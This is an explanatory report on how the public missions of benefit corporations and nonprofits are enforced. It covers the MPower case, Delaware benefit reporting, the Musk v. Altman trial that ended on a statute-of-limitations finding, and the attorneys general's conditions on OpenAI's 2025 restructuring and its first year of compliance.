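MPower's mission played almost no part in the case. According to Morrison Foerster, the plaintiffs used the words "public benefit" once in their complaint, to describe what kind of company MPower was. They did not mention the public benefit stated in the company's charter or explain how the deal might affect students.

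The financing may well have helped students, who would gain nothing from a lender that ran out of money. It may also have hurt them in the long run, because the new owners could stop lending to students whose loans earned too little. The court did not have to consider either possibility. Cooley points out that MPower's directors won because the plaintiffs never properly alleged a failure to balance, not because the record showed that the directors had balanced competing interests.

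The plaintiffs had good reason to focus on price, because their shares stood to lose most of their voting power and perhaps much of their value. A stockholder who sued to enforce the mission would pay for lawyers and might win an order that reduced the company's profits. The protections for directors make damages unlikely, so a law firm paid a share of the winnings would have little reason to take the case.

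A stockholder with other motives might still try to enforce the duty. Suppose a foundation owns 3% of a student lender that decides to stop lending to students from poor countries. The foundation could first ask for the board's records, which Cook twice noted MPower's stockholders could have done. If the minutes show that the directors never discussed the students, the foundation could reasonably argue that the decision was uninformed. It could then ask the court to suspend the new policy, at least until the board has considered the students.

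But if the minutes show that the directors read a report on the students, discussed it for an hour and chose profit anyway, the foundation would probably lose. The duty to balance therefore affects how a board decides much more than what it decides. Lawyers have drawn the same lesson from the MPower case and now tell boards to record that they considered each interest. That record could become a routine paragraph pasted into every set of minutes. Gibson Dunn warns that the quality of the discussion will matter more than formal references to each interest, but a judge who sees only the minutes may struggle to assess that quality.

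A vague mission makes it harder for a board to show that it was informed. Cooley advises companies to define their public benefit precisely, because directors can balance only the interests they have identified. MPower's directors could at least have asked how many students would lose their loans, but a board with a duty to benefit humanity would first have to decide what to ask.

### Benefit reports

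Regular reports could help stockholders find out whether a company is neglecting its mission. Section 366 of the Delaware Code requires a PBC to send its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must describe the board's objectives for the public benefit and its standards for measuring progress, give "objective factual information" based on those standards, and assess how well the company has done.

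The board chooses the objectives and the standards, so it can set an easy test. A student lender could promise to answer applicants' emails within two days and then report that it fully met its objective. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or let an outsider check the results unless its certificate or bylaws require it. The Model Act is stricter on paper because it requires an annual public report that uses a third party's standard.

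Early compliance with such rules was poor. *An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by the law professor J. Haskell Murray, checked benefit corporations in several states and found that fewer than one in ten had produced the reports the law required. Many of these companies were probably tiny, with owners who did not know about the rule, so the figure is a poor guide to what a large PBC with a legal department does today. An outsider would also find it hard to repeat the study in Delaware, where a company can comply without showing its report to anyone but its stockholders.

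Delaware's PBC statute sets no penalty for a missing report, though Morrison Foerster reminds boards that the report is a legal obligation, not a marketing exercise. Minnesota revokes a company's benefit status if it does not file one. This punishes a company that values the status, but it also lets a company escape its mission by not filing. Delaware's approach may work better, because a stockholder with only a few shares could perhaps sue for a missing report. The statute's 2% ownership threshold applies to lawsuits over how directors balance interests, not to lawsuits over reports.

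### Giving up PBC status

Stockholders who dislike the balancing duty can also vote to end it. Delaware used to make this difficult by requiring more than a simple majority of stockholders to approve a move into or out of the form. In 2020 it dropped that requirement and ended a special right that let stockholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC have a court value their shares. Under the ordinary rule for changing a certificate, which now applies, the board must propose the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it.

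The same reform made it easier to become a PBC, which was its main attraction. Investors may be more willing to try the form if they know the company can leave it. A company that wants a more durable mission can use its certificate to require a larger majority for leaving, or to give a particular group of stockholders a veto.

Charities have much less freedom than PBCs to abandon a purpose. Hahnemann's board could not spend old gifts on its new purposes, and a charity that sells its hospital usually has to dedicate the proceeds to a similar cause. A PBC's property belongs to a business, and the company can drop its public benefit without official approval or a payment to a foundation. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2024, about a year after its founding.

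Directors presumably still have to balance interests when they propose to give up PBC status, because the company is a PBC until the change takes effect. But the safe harbor would protect that decision too. Delaware does block one possible way to leave charity law by barring a nonprofit corporation from merging with a PBC.

### Does the form work without enforcement?

Critics of benefit corporations argue that the form lets a company advertise a public mission that nobody is likely to enforce. Customers may pay more, and employees may accept lower salaries, because they believe in a promise they cannot enforce in court. Directors, they add, can use the mission to excuse poor profits and their duty to stockholders to excuse neglecting the mission.

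Defenders reply that the form was always meant mainly to protect directors. A board that wants to put the public first no longer has to pretend that doing so will make stockholders richer. This protection matters most in a takeover. Morrison Foerster calls a PBC's charter a "sweet pill", in contrast to craigslist's poison pill, because it can let directors refuse a higher bid from a buyer who does not support the mission. Directors can do this with more confidence after Cook's ruling.

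The defenders are right that a law can be useful even if nobody sues under it. Directors often follow their lawyers' advice, and lawyers now tell PBC boards to put the public benefit on the agenda. Some directors will take the discussion seriously and change their minds. But while the law lets directors act on concern for the public, it does very little to create that concern, because directors who care little about the public are just as well protected, provided they are informed and disinterested.

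It also lasts only as long as the directors stay in office. In most PBCs the stockholders elect the board, so a director who turns down a generous bid may be voted out at the next election. MPower's lenders now have the right to choose a majority of its directors. If they convert their debt, they will also have enough votes to end its PBC status, unless its certificate requires a majority larger than 85%.

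## Musk v. Altman: a donor's attempt to enforce OpenAI's mission

Elon Musk was one of the largest donors to OpenAI before it had stockholders, giving about $38 million. In 2024 he sued, arguing that the nonprofit had held his money in trust and that its leaders had used the money to build a for-profit business. The case probably came closer than any other to a ruling on whether an AI developer had abandoned a public mission. But in May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed.

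### From donations to investors

Most of the undisputed history comes from the judge's ruling of January 2026, which FindLaw published as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others. They wanted "someone other than Google" to develop artificial general intelligence, and agreed that a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Musk gave $5 million a quarter from 2016 to 2017, and another $12.7 million for office rent, the last of it in September 2020.

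During 2017 the founders came to believe they needed far more money than donors would give. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned toward a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". On September 20 Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their startup. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's rent.

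In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which would cap investors' returns and put the mission ahead of profit. The nonprofit would share in any returns above the cap, but the cap was more than $250 billion. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, $2 billion in March 2021, $10 billion in January 2023 and $750 million in late 2024.

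The nonprofit's board still controlled the business, at least formally. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on August 5.

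### The rulings before trial

Musk asked the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company while the case continued. To get such an order, a plaintiff usually has to show that he is likely to win. In March 2025 she refused, because Musk had no signed gift agreement and she thought it a toss-up whether his emails with the other founders had created a trust. But she wrote that if there was a trust, the balance of hardship would favor Musk, and she offered him an early trial.

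Musk's AI company, xAI, had joined the lawsuit and accused OpenAI of pressing investors not to fund its rivals. The judge found this claim less convincing. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, xAI relied on newspaper articles, which she rejected as hearsay, and could not produce a statement from any investor.

That April she split the case in two, putting the claims about OpenAI's mission first and the antitrust claims later. In May she dismissed some claims but let the charitable trust claim proceed. Later that year she refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims, which accuse Musk of a "years-long harassment campaign", The American Bazaar reported.

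OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant this only if the evidence, read in the other side's favor, leaves nothing for a trial to settle. Gonzalez Rogers denied the request in January 2026. She confirmed that Musk could sue as a donor under the modern Restatement, and added that he had kept a right to advise on his gifts and had some evidence that he attached conditions to them.

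OpenAI also argued that California's statute on charity lawsuits could not apply to a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. The judge disagreed, because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, worked mainly there, and had allegedly broken its duties there. If other judges follow her, a charity that operates mainly in California cannot avoid the state's rules on standing by incorporating elsewhere.

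#### Gifts through intermediaries

Musk gave most of the money to OpenAI through intermediaries. Before OpenAI had tax-exempt status, he gave through YC.org, a charity that accepted donations on OpenAI's behalf. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. These funds let a donor take a tax deduction immediately and recommend later which charity should get the money. The fund owns the money in the meantime and does not have to follow the recommendation.

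OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money in exchange for a tax deduction. It relied on a 2022 case in which a federal appeals court ruled against Philip Pinkert, who had sued Schwab over the fees it charged his donor-advised fund. Gonzalez Rogers thought the cases were different because Pinkert had kept no say over fees, whereas Musk had kept the right to recommend a recipient, had used it, and was now complaining about what that recipient did. Nobody could name an occasion when an intermediary had failed to pass on his money. She also thought a ruling for OpenAI would make many charitable trusts harder to enforce.

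This result makes sense if donors are to help enforce charitable purposes, since many large gifts now pass through such funds. But it lets a donor claim a deduction for giving up control of money and then sue over how the charity used it. That is easier to accept if any money the donor wins goes to charity. But according to a later court filing by OpenAI (2026), the only remedy Musk listed on January 16, the day after the ruling, was a payment of more than $100 billion from the OpenAI nonprofit to himself.

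#### "Stay nonprofit and open source"

OpenAI argued that Musk had only supported its general mission, which would not create a separate trust. Musk said he had given his money on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and would remain a nonprofit.

Gonzalez Rogers held that a donor's purpose can be specific even if the charity already pursues it. For example, a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" creates a trust even though the hospital already does research. She left the question of whether Musk had attached his two terms for trial.

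The comparison to a donor's gift for hospital research works better for open source than for nonprofit status. A hospital can spend a donor's money on research, but being a nonprofit is a legal form, and the OpenAI nonprofit still exists. Musk therefore needed the nonprofit term to be read more broadly, as a promise not to move the nonprofit's work into a company with investors.

The timing of Musk's donations was also a problem. He had already given most of the money when he sent his clearest written demand, in a September 2017 email. He gave just under $10 million after leaving the board, so a trust that began with that email might have covered only about a quarter of his gifts. To cover the rest, he had to rely on what the founders had told one another in 2015 and on the certificate's heavily qualified promise of open source.

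#### The claim against Microsoft

Musk accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust. He had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of the breach, because investing in OpenAI was not enough to make it liable. His best evidence was a March 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Gonzalez Rogers thought this and other evidence strong enough for a trial, though she dismissed two other claims against Microsoft.

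### The trial

Musk changed his demands in April 2026, weeks before the trial, asking that any money go to OpenAI's nonprofit and that Altman be removed. OpenAI accused him of "sandbagging" and called the new remedies legally improper. The new demands made the lawsuit look much more like an attempt to enforce a charity's purpose. Michigan Public reported that by the end of the trial, OpenAI and Microsoft could be ordered to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, and Musk also wanted Brockman dismissed. He had also asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

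On April 24 the judge let Musk drop his fraud claims, which left two of his original 26 claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). Those two, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, went to trial with the related claim against Microsoft. Musk no longer had to prove that anyone had lied to him to get his money, but he still had to prove that a trust existed and that OpenAI's leaders had breached it.

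#### The case that OpenAI abandoned its mission

Musk's lawyers relied heavily on Brockman's journal. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit, Brockman wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". If they became a benefit corporation three months later, he added, "then it was a lie". He also thought it would be "morally bankrupt" to convert the nonprofit without Musk. In another entry he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

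Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, told the jury that "you can't steal a charity". He compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the museum and sold the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The 2019 asset transfer supports the comparison, since the nonprofit gave up its staff and nearly all its inventions. So does a plan Altman shared with Microsoft in 2022, which included removing the nonprofit "from formal control".

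Twelve former OpenAI employees also told the court, in April 2025, that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. At the trial, jurors heard hours of testimony about the board's attempt to dismiss Altman. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former head of technology, said in a recording that she had worried about Altman telling one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*.

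#### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI denied that anyone had promised Musk it would remain a nonprofit forever, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that he had given his money without conditions. In her closing argument, she said that no document and no other witness supported Musk's account, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

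Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI. When they refused, they said, he stopped funding it, tried to merge it into Tesla and abandoned it, expecting it to fail. He sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor.

OpenAI's lawyers also argued that it needed investors to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026) and that its mission continues. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they repeatedly pointed out that the nonprofit's stake in the business was worth about $200 billion, which made it one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world.

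OpenAI's strongest argument is that it needed money. A charity that could not afford to build advanced AI would have had little influence over who benefited from it, and Musk himself had proposed using Tesla's money. But that need does not explain why the profit cap had to be so high, or why OpenAI stopped publishing its most valuable work. The size of the nonprofit's stake is a good answer to the charge that somebody stole the charity's wealth, but a weaker one to the charge that the charity gave up its purpose. Similarly, the billions that Blue Cross of California paid to foundations did not keep the insurer to its old mission.

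Brockman's journal is embarrassing, but it mostly shows his private intentions, not the terms Musk had attached to his gifts, so it would have mattered more to the fraud claims that Musk had just dropped. The entry about money is also relevant because OpenAI's certificate says that the organization is not organized for anyone's private gain.

#### The verdict

Judges traditionally decide claims for breach of trust. Gonzalez Rogers had a nine-member jury advise her on liability and planned to decide the remedies herself. The jurors began deliberating on the morning of May 18. Meanwhile, Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, was explaining to the judge how he had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, more than 3,500 times what Musk gave. The clerk announced a verdict about an hour into his testimony.

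The jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and it did not go past the first question on the verdict form. The judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. According to Goldman, she said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case "on the spot". She also told the lawyers that Wazzan's damages figures were not linked to the facts of the case, ForkLog reported.

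The verdict depended on what Musk had known and when, so jurors could have distrusted Altman completely and still found that Musk had waited too long. Molo was therefore wrong when he told them that the defendants could not win unless the jury believed Altman.

### Why the claims were too late

The statute of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. In California, this period may not begin until the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. The American Bazaar reported that, counting back from the day Musk sued, the cut-off dates were August 5, 2021, for the trust claim and August 5, 2022, for unjust enrichment. The cut-off for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added later, was November 14, 2021.

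The order on FindLaw contains most of the evidence about what Musk knew:

| Date | Event | What Musk knew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2017 | Musk demands a commitment to nonprofit status | He later testified that he had begun to suspect he was being "swindled" |
| August 2018 | Altman circulates terms for OpenAI LP | Altman sent them to him, and he did not reply |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces OpenAI LP | He had a draft of the announcement, but apparently not the size of the cap or news of the asset transfer |
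| September 2020 | News breaks that Microsoft has an exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 model | He wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
| August 5, 2021 | Cut-off for the trust claim | |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | He said this was when he discovered the breach |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until the 2023 investment removed the profit caps. That deal still limited what Microsoft could take out, initially to $60 billion, but the limit was to rise by 20% a year from 2025 and would have doubled in about four years. OpenAI replied that Musk had stopped his direct donations in 2017 and that everyone had known about the for-profit company since 2019. Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this ground before trial because the two sides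 disagreed about the facts.

Musk had some good evidence. In March 2019 Altman told him that investors in OpenAI LP "should never expect a profit", which is hard to reconcile with a cap above $250 billion. But a donor who has reason to suspect a breach cannot wait to sue until he knows every detail. Musk had received the terms of the new company, and more than ten months before the cut-off he accused OpenAI of being captured, so the jury's finding is not surprising.

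The deadline for suing is much harder to meet when a charity changes slowly. Queen of Angels stopped running a hospital on a clear date, when it leased its hospital out. If Musk had sued OpenAI in the spring of 2019, OpenAI would have replied that the nonprofit was still in control, that investors' returns were capped and that the mission came first. A judge might well have thought that nothing had gone wrong yet. By 2023 the evidence of a change was much stronger, but OpenAI could say that Musk had known about the important step for years. Such a donor has to sue early with a weak case, or wait for a stronger one and risk missing the deadline.

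California courts sometimes treat each breach of a continuing duty as a new wrong with its own deadline for suing. A donor could try to use this rule to challenge OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization, which came after Musk had sued. But the argument could be hard to win, because Musk's own trust claim failed even though the 2023 investment fell within the three-year limit.

A deadline for suing protects people who have relied on how a company is set up. By the time Musk sued, Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI's for-profit companies, and other investors and employees had also relied on the structure. A deadline also limits how long a donor can wait to see whether a company succeeds before challenging it. Without that limit, the threat of a lawsuit becomes more valuable as the company grows. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said Musk had waited in this way and kept his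 claims "to use them as a weapon" against a competitor.

California's attorney general has much longer to sue. Under section 12596 of the state's Government Code, the AG has ten years after a claim arises to enforce a charitable trust. If the 2019 transfer was a breach, the AG could sue over it until 2029. The longer period makes sense because the public cannot watch a charity's affairs as closely as a founder and former co-chair can. But it helps only if the AG wants to sue, and in April 2025 California's AG declined to join Musk's case.

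### What the court did not decide

The verdict form, which The Decoder published, shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, whether its terms required OpenAI to stay nonprofit and open source, or whether the 2019 transfer or the Microsoft deals breached any such trust. They also didn't decide whether Altman and Brockman unjustly enriched themselves or whether Microsoft knew of any wrong, and the judge never had to choose a remedy.

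Both sides have claimed more than the jury found. Savitt called the decision "substantive" and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "stories, not facts". But they could have believed most of what Musk said about 2017 and still found that he sued too late. His testimony that he had felt tricked that year helped OpenAI on timing. Musk said there was "no question" that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that he had lost on a "calendar technicality". The jury did not find that they had stolen a charity, and the deadline is more than a technicality because it protects people from old claims.

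Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's corporate form, its openness and its money, all of which a court can check. Even a complete verdict on them would not have settled whether OpenAI's work benefits humanity. When Molo asked what one of his witnesses, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, could discuss, the judge replied that the risk of AI causing human extinction was outside the scope of the trial.

### After the verdict

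Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, but his lawyers said in court that they were preserving the right to appeal and had not decided how to proceed. Musk also said the ruling created "a precedent to loot charities", but a jury's finding about what one donor knew does not bind other courts.

An appeal on the facts would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings. Musk would have a better chance if he could show a legal error, for example in how the judge explained when a gradual breach begins. OpenAI could respond by asking the appeals court to reject donor standing altogether, which might produce the first higher-court ruling on that question in a case about AI.

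No written judgment, request for a new trial or notice of appeal appears to have become public since the verdict. A losing party usually can't appeal until the trial court has dealt with every claim, and parts of this case are still open. The second phase of the case included Musk's antitrust claims, which have not gone to trial, and OpenAI's counterclaims. The judge's comment that the trial had shown "a lot of competition in this particular industry" will not help Musk's antitrust case, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*.

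On July 1 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and every other claim without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). If the two sides settle everything, no appeals court will review the case.

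## The attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI and what followed

While Musk's lawsuit awaited trial, the attorneys general of Delaware and California were deciding whether to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. In October 2025 they agreed not to oppose it, subject to about twenty conditions that turned parts of a very broad mission into more specific promises. Thirteen months later, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the safety of its AI testing, but under laws that apply to any business.

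### The first plan and the final one

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit into a PBC. Under Delaware law, she represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta.

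OpenAI's first plan, published in December 2024, followed the usual pattern of a conversion. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have no more control over the company than any other minority stockholder, according to the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign led by a former OpenAI employee and staff of two advocacy groups. The press put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

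In an April 2025 petition posted by the San Francisco Foundation, critics asked Bonta to step in. They argued that California law dedicated all of OpenAI's assets to charity and that OpenAI had been failing to protect them for years. OpenAI (2025) replied in May that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations, and denied breaching any charitable trust.

By then OpenAI had dropped the most disputed part of its plan. On May 5 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC, a change that Jennings's office says the two attorneys general prompted. Not For Private Gain still objected, because the nonprofit's board had been able to manage the business directly and a controlling stockholder has less power than that. The attorneys general would lose power too, because they supervise the nonprofit's board and would have little basis in charity law for challenging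 a decision the board could no longer control.

The review also gave the attorneys general leverage over OpenAI's products. On September 5 they wrote to the board about reports of ChatGPT's interactions with users, especially children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). One case involved Adam Raine, who had killed himself. In the letter, quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, they said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it.

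OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. Its chair, Bret Taylor, told Fortune (2025) that the company had "made several changes" after talking to the attorneys general. The table compares the result with what came before, drawing mainly on Not For Private Gain's analysis. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the Foundation's board.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
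| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints the Group's directors; SSC must approve safety and security decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | About $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| AGs' oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost none over the business | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new conditions |

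Microsoft got about 27% of the Group, and employees and other investors own the rest. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett told Route Fifty that it is unusual for a minority stakeholder to oversee a company in this way (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025).

### Did the nonprofit get a fair price?

The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, so the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above those caps. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, compared the outcome to talking a mugger down to half your money.

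Whether the nonprofit lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If investors' returns never reach the old caps, the nonprofit is better off, because 26% of the company is worth far more than 2%. But if OpenAI becomes enormously valuable, the caps would have sent most of that value to the nonprofit. Obsolete describes a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion and Microsoft, under the old caps, gets less than 1% of it. The Foundation's 26% would then be worth about $8 trillion before any dilution, whereas under the caps it might have had nearly everything. Obsolete reasonably points out that investors would hardly have fought to remove the caps if they saw no chance of reaching them.

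The warrant narrows the gap by giving the Foundation more shares if the Group's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI says the number of shares grows with the price. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the Foundation toward moving fast, when it is supposed to restrain the company. OpenAI has not disclosed the full terms of the warrant or of the old caps, so outsiders cannot work out whether the exchange was fair. Jennings had her own financial adviser, and Bonta's agreement lists the deal's fairness to the nonprofit among the points he relied on.

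### What California's memorandum requires

Bonta set out his conditions in a signed agreement with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). It has 28 clauses, several of which are standard legal terms.

The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares, Class N, which give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the Group's directors and the power to remove them. The Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell a material part of its assets or create other shares that can vote on directors. Under the Group's certificate, a two-thirds vote of stockholders can also remove a director, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation owns 26% of the Group, the other stockholders would need about nine-tenths of their own shares to remove a director against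 its wishes, and the Foundation would then choose the replacement.

The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide when, "if ever", to give up the Class N shares. The most important protections last only as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The directors would have to believe that giving up control served the mission, and Bonta could sue if he thought they had breached their duties. But most of them are also directors of the company that the Foundation would no longer control.

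#### Safety decisions

On safety and security issues, the Group's directors must consider only the mission, not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than the ordinary duty of PBC directors, which is to balance stockholders' interests with the public benefit and the interests of others the company affects. Suppose OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a new model, and fixing it would delay the release by two months and cost $500 million in sales. An ordinary PBC's board could weigh that loss against the danger, but the Group's board may not consider the loss to stockholders.

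The clause is less strict than it sounds. Directors could argue that delaying a useful product would harm the mission, because people would have to wait for it or a less careful competitor would take the lead. A judge would find it hard to tell whether they believed this or were thinking about sales. The memorandum also does not define a safety and security issue, and OpenAI has not published its own interpretation. A decision about lobbying against a safety law, for example, might not count as one.

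The SSC can require safety measures, including halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Foundation and the Group must sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, cannot be a director of the Group, but he can attend all its board meetings and gets the same information as its directors. The committee's authority comes partly from a board resolution of September 2024 that OpenAI has kept private.

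#### Directors, reports and notice

Within a year, at least one Foundation director besides Kolter had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Most of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board decides which of them have a conflict of interest. The Group must give the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each organization.

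The Group must publish a report at least once a year showing progress toward the mission. Delaware's PBC statute requires only a statement to stockholders every two years. Members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior people from the Group must be available four times a year.

The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. The 21 days start only once he has all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot use up the time with a vague letter. The clause does not give him a veto, so if he objected, he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court, possibly within three weeks. The list does not mention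 giving up the Class N shares, though that would probably count as a change of control.

### Facts and judgments

Some of these promises are easy to check from public records. Others depend on judgment or on facts that only OpenAI and the attorneys general can see.

| Promise | What would show whether OpenAI kept it | Can an outsider check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters in California | Office locations | Yes |
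| Same mission for Foundation and Group | Certificates | Yes |
| Second Foundation-only director | Lists of directors | Yes |
| Annual public report | The report | Yes, but whether it demonstrates progress is a matter of judgment |
| Meetings, notice and training | Private records | No |
| SSC's approval right | Unpublished contract | No |
| Enough staff and technology for the Foundation | Unpublished agreement | No, and the need must be reasonable |
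| Independent majority on the Group's board | Directors' outside interests | Partly, but the Group's board judges conflicts |
| Measures to reduce risks to teenagers | Changes to products | Partly, but there is no standard for how much is enough |
| Only the mission on safety and security | Directors' reasons | No, and it depends on judgment |

The promise that would do most to protect the mission is also the hardest to check, because it concerns directors' reasons for decisions such as approving a release. Those reasons may not be recorded even in the minutes, whereas anyone can confirm a new director's appointment on a website.

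The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking any of these promises. HCA had to pay for its shortfall in Kansas City because its agreement named a sum and a recipient, and OpenAI's agreement has neither. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. Such an order would work well for a missing report or an unfilled board seat. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so he could also argue that the promise no longer binds him if it had not. But a judge would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors had put in billions of dollars. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's consent.

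### Delaware's conditions

Jennings imposed nearly the same conditions in a Statement of No Objection, covering control, the mission, the SSC's powers, and the Foundation's access to the Group's technology and staff. Not For Private Gain quotes her warning after the restructuring that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Her authority over OpenAI's nonprofit is also more straightforward than the other attorney general's, because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation.

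The main difference is that Bonta also got promises about California. OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters there, and the memorandum's introduction mentions the company's thousands of jobs and the tax revenue it brings the state. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's promise to stay alongside the protection of its charitable assets. A mission to benefit all of humanity gives no obvious reason to prefer one state's economy. Obsolete concluded that the approval was more a political decision than a legal one, and noted that OpenAI executives had privately raised the possibility of leaving California. Sam Altman has said he told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave.

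There is also a good legal reason for the promise. In Musk's case, the judge applied California's rules on charity lawsuits to OpenAI partly because OpenAI operated mainly in California. If the company moved to Texas, Bonta would have a harder time supervising it.

### The first year

Not For Private Gain (2026) checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments in September 2026. It found that OpenAI had kept five and partly kept one, and that two were not yet due. It rated three as "potentially noncompliant" and one as uncertain. For the other eight, it presumed compliance because nothing public suggested otherwise. The group opposed the restructuring and had good reason to look for violations, but it still could not confirm whether OpenAI was keeping many of the commitments.

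OpenAI committed to appointing a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. California's text refers to a "current" Foundation director, which might have meant someone already on the board in October 2025, but Delaware's text does not include that word. Even OpenAI's critics accept that Christiano's appointment satisfied the condition. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. Two of those nine, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July 2026 and run companies that are OpenAI customers.

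The other was the annual public report. Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI had not published one. It expected the first report soon because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025, though the memorandum does not give a date for the report. The group asked OpenAI to explain in it when the SSC had used its powers and what staff the committee had.

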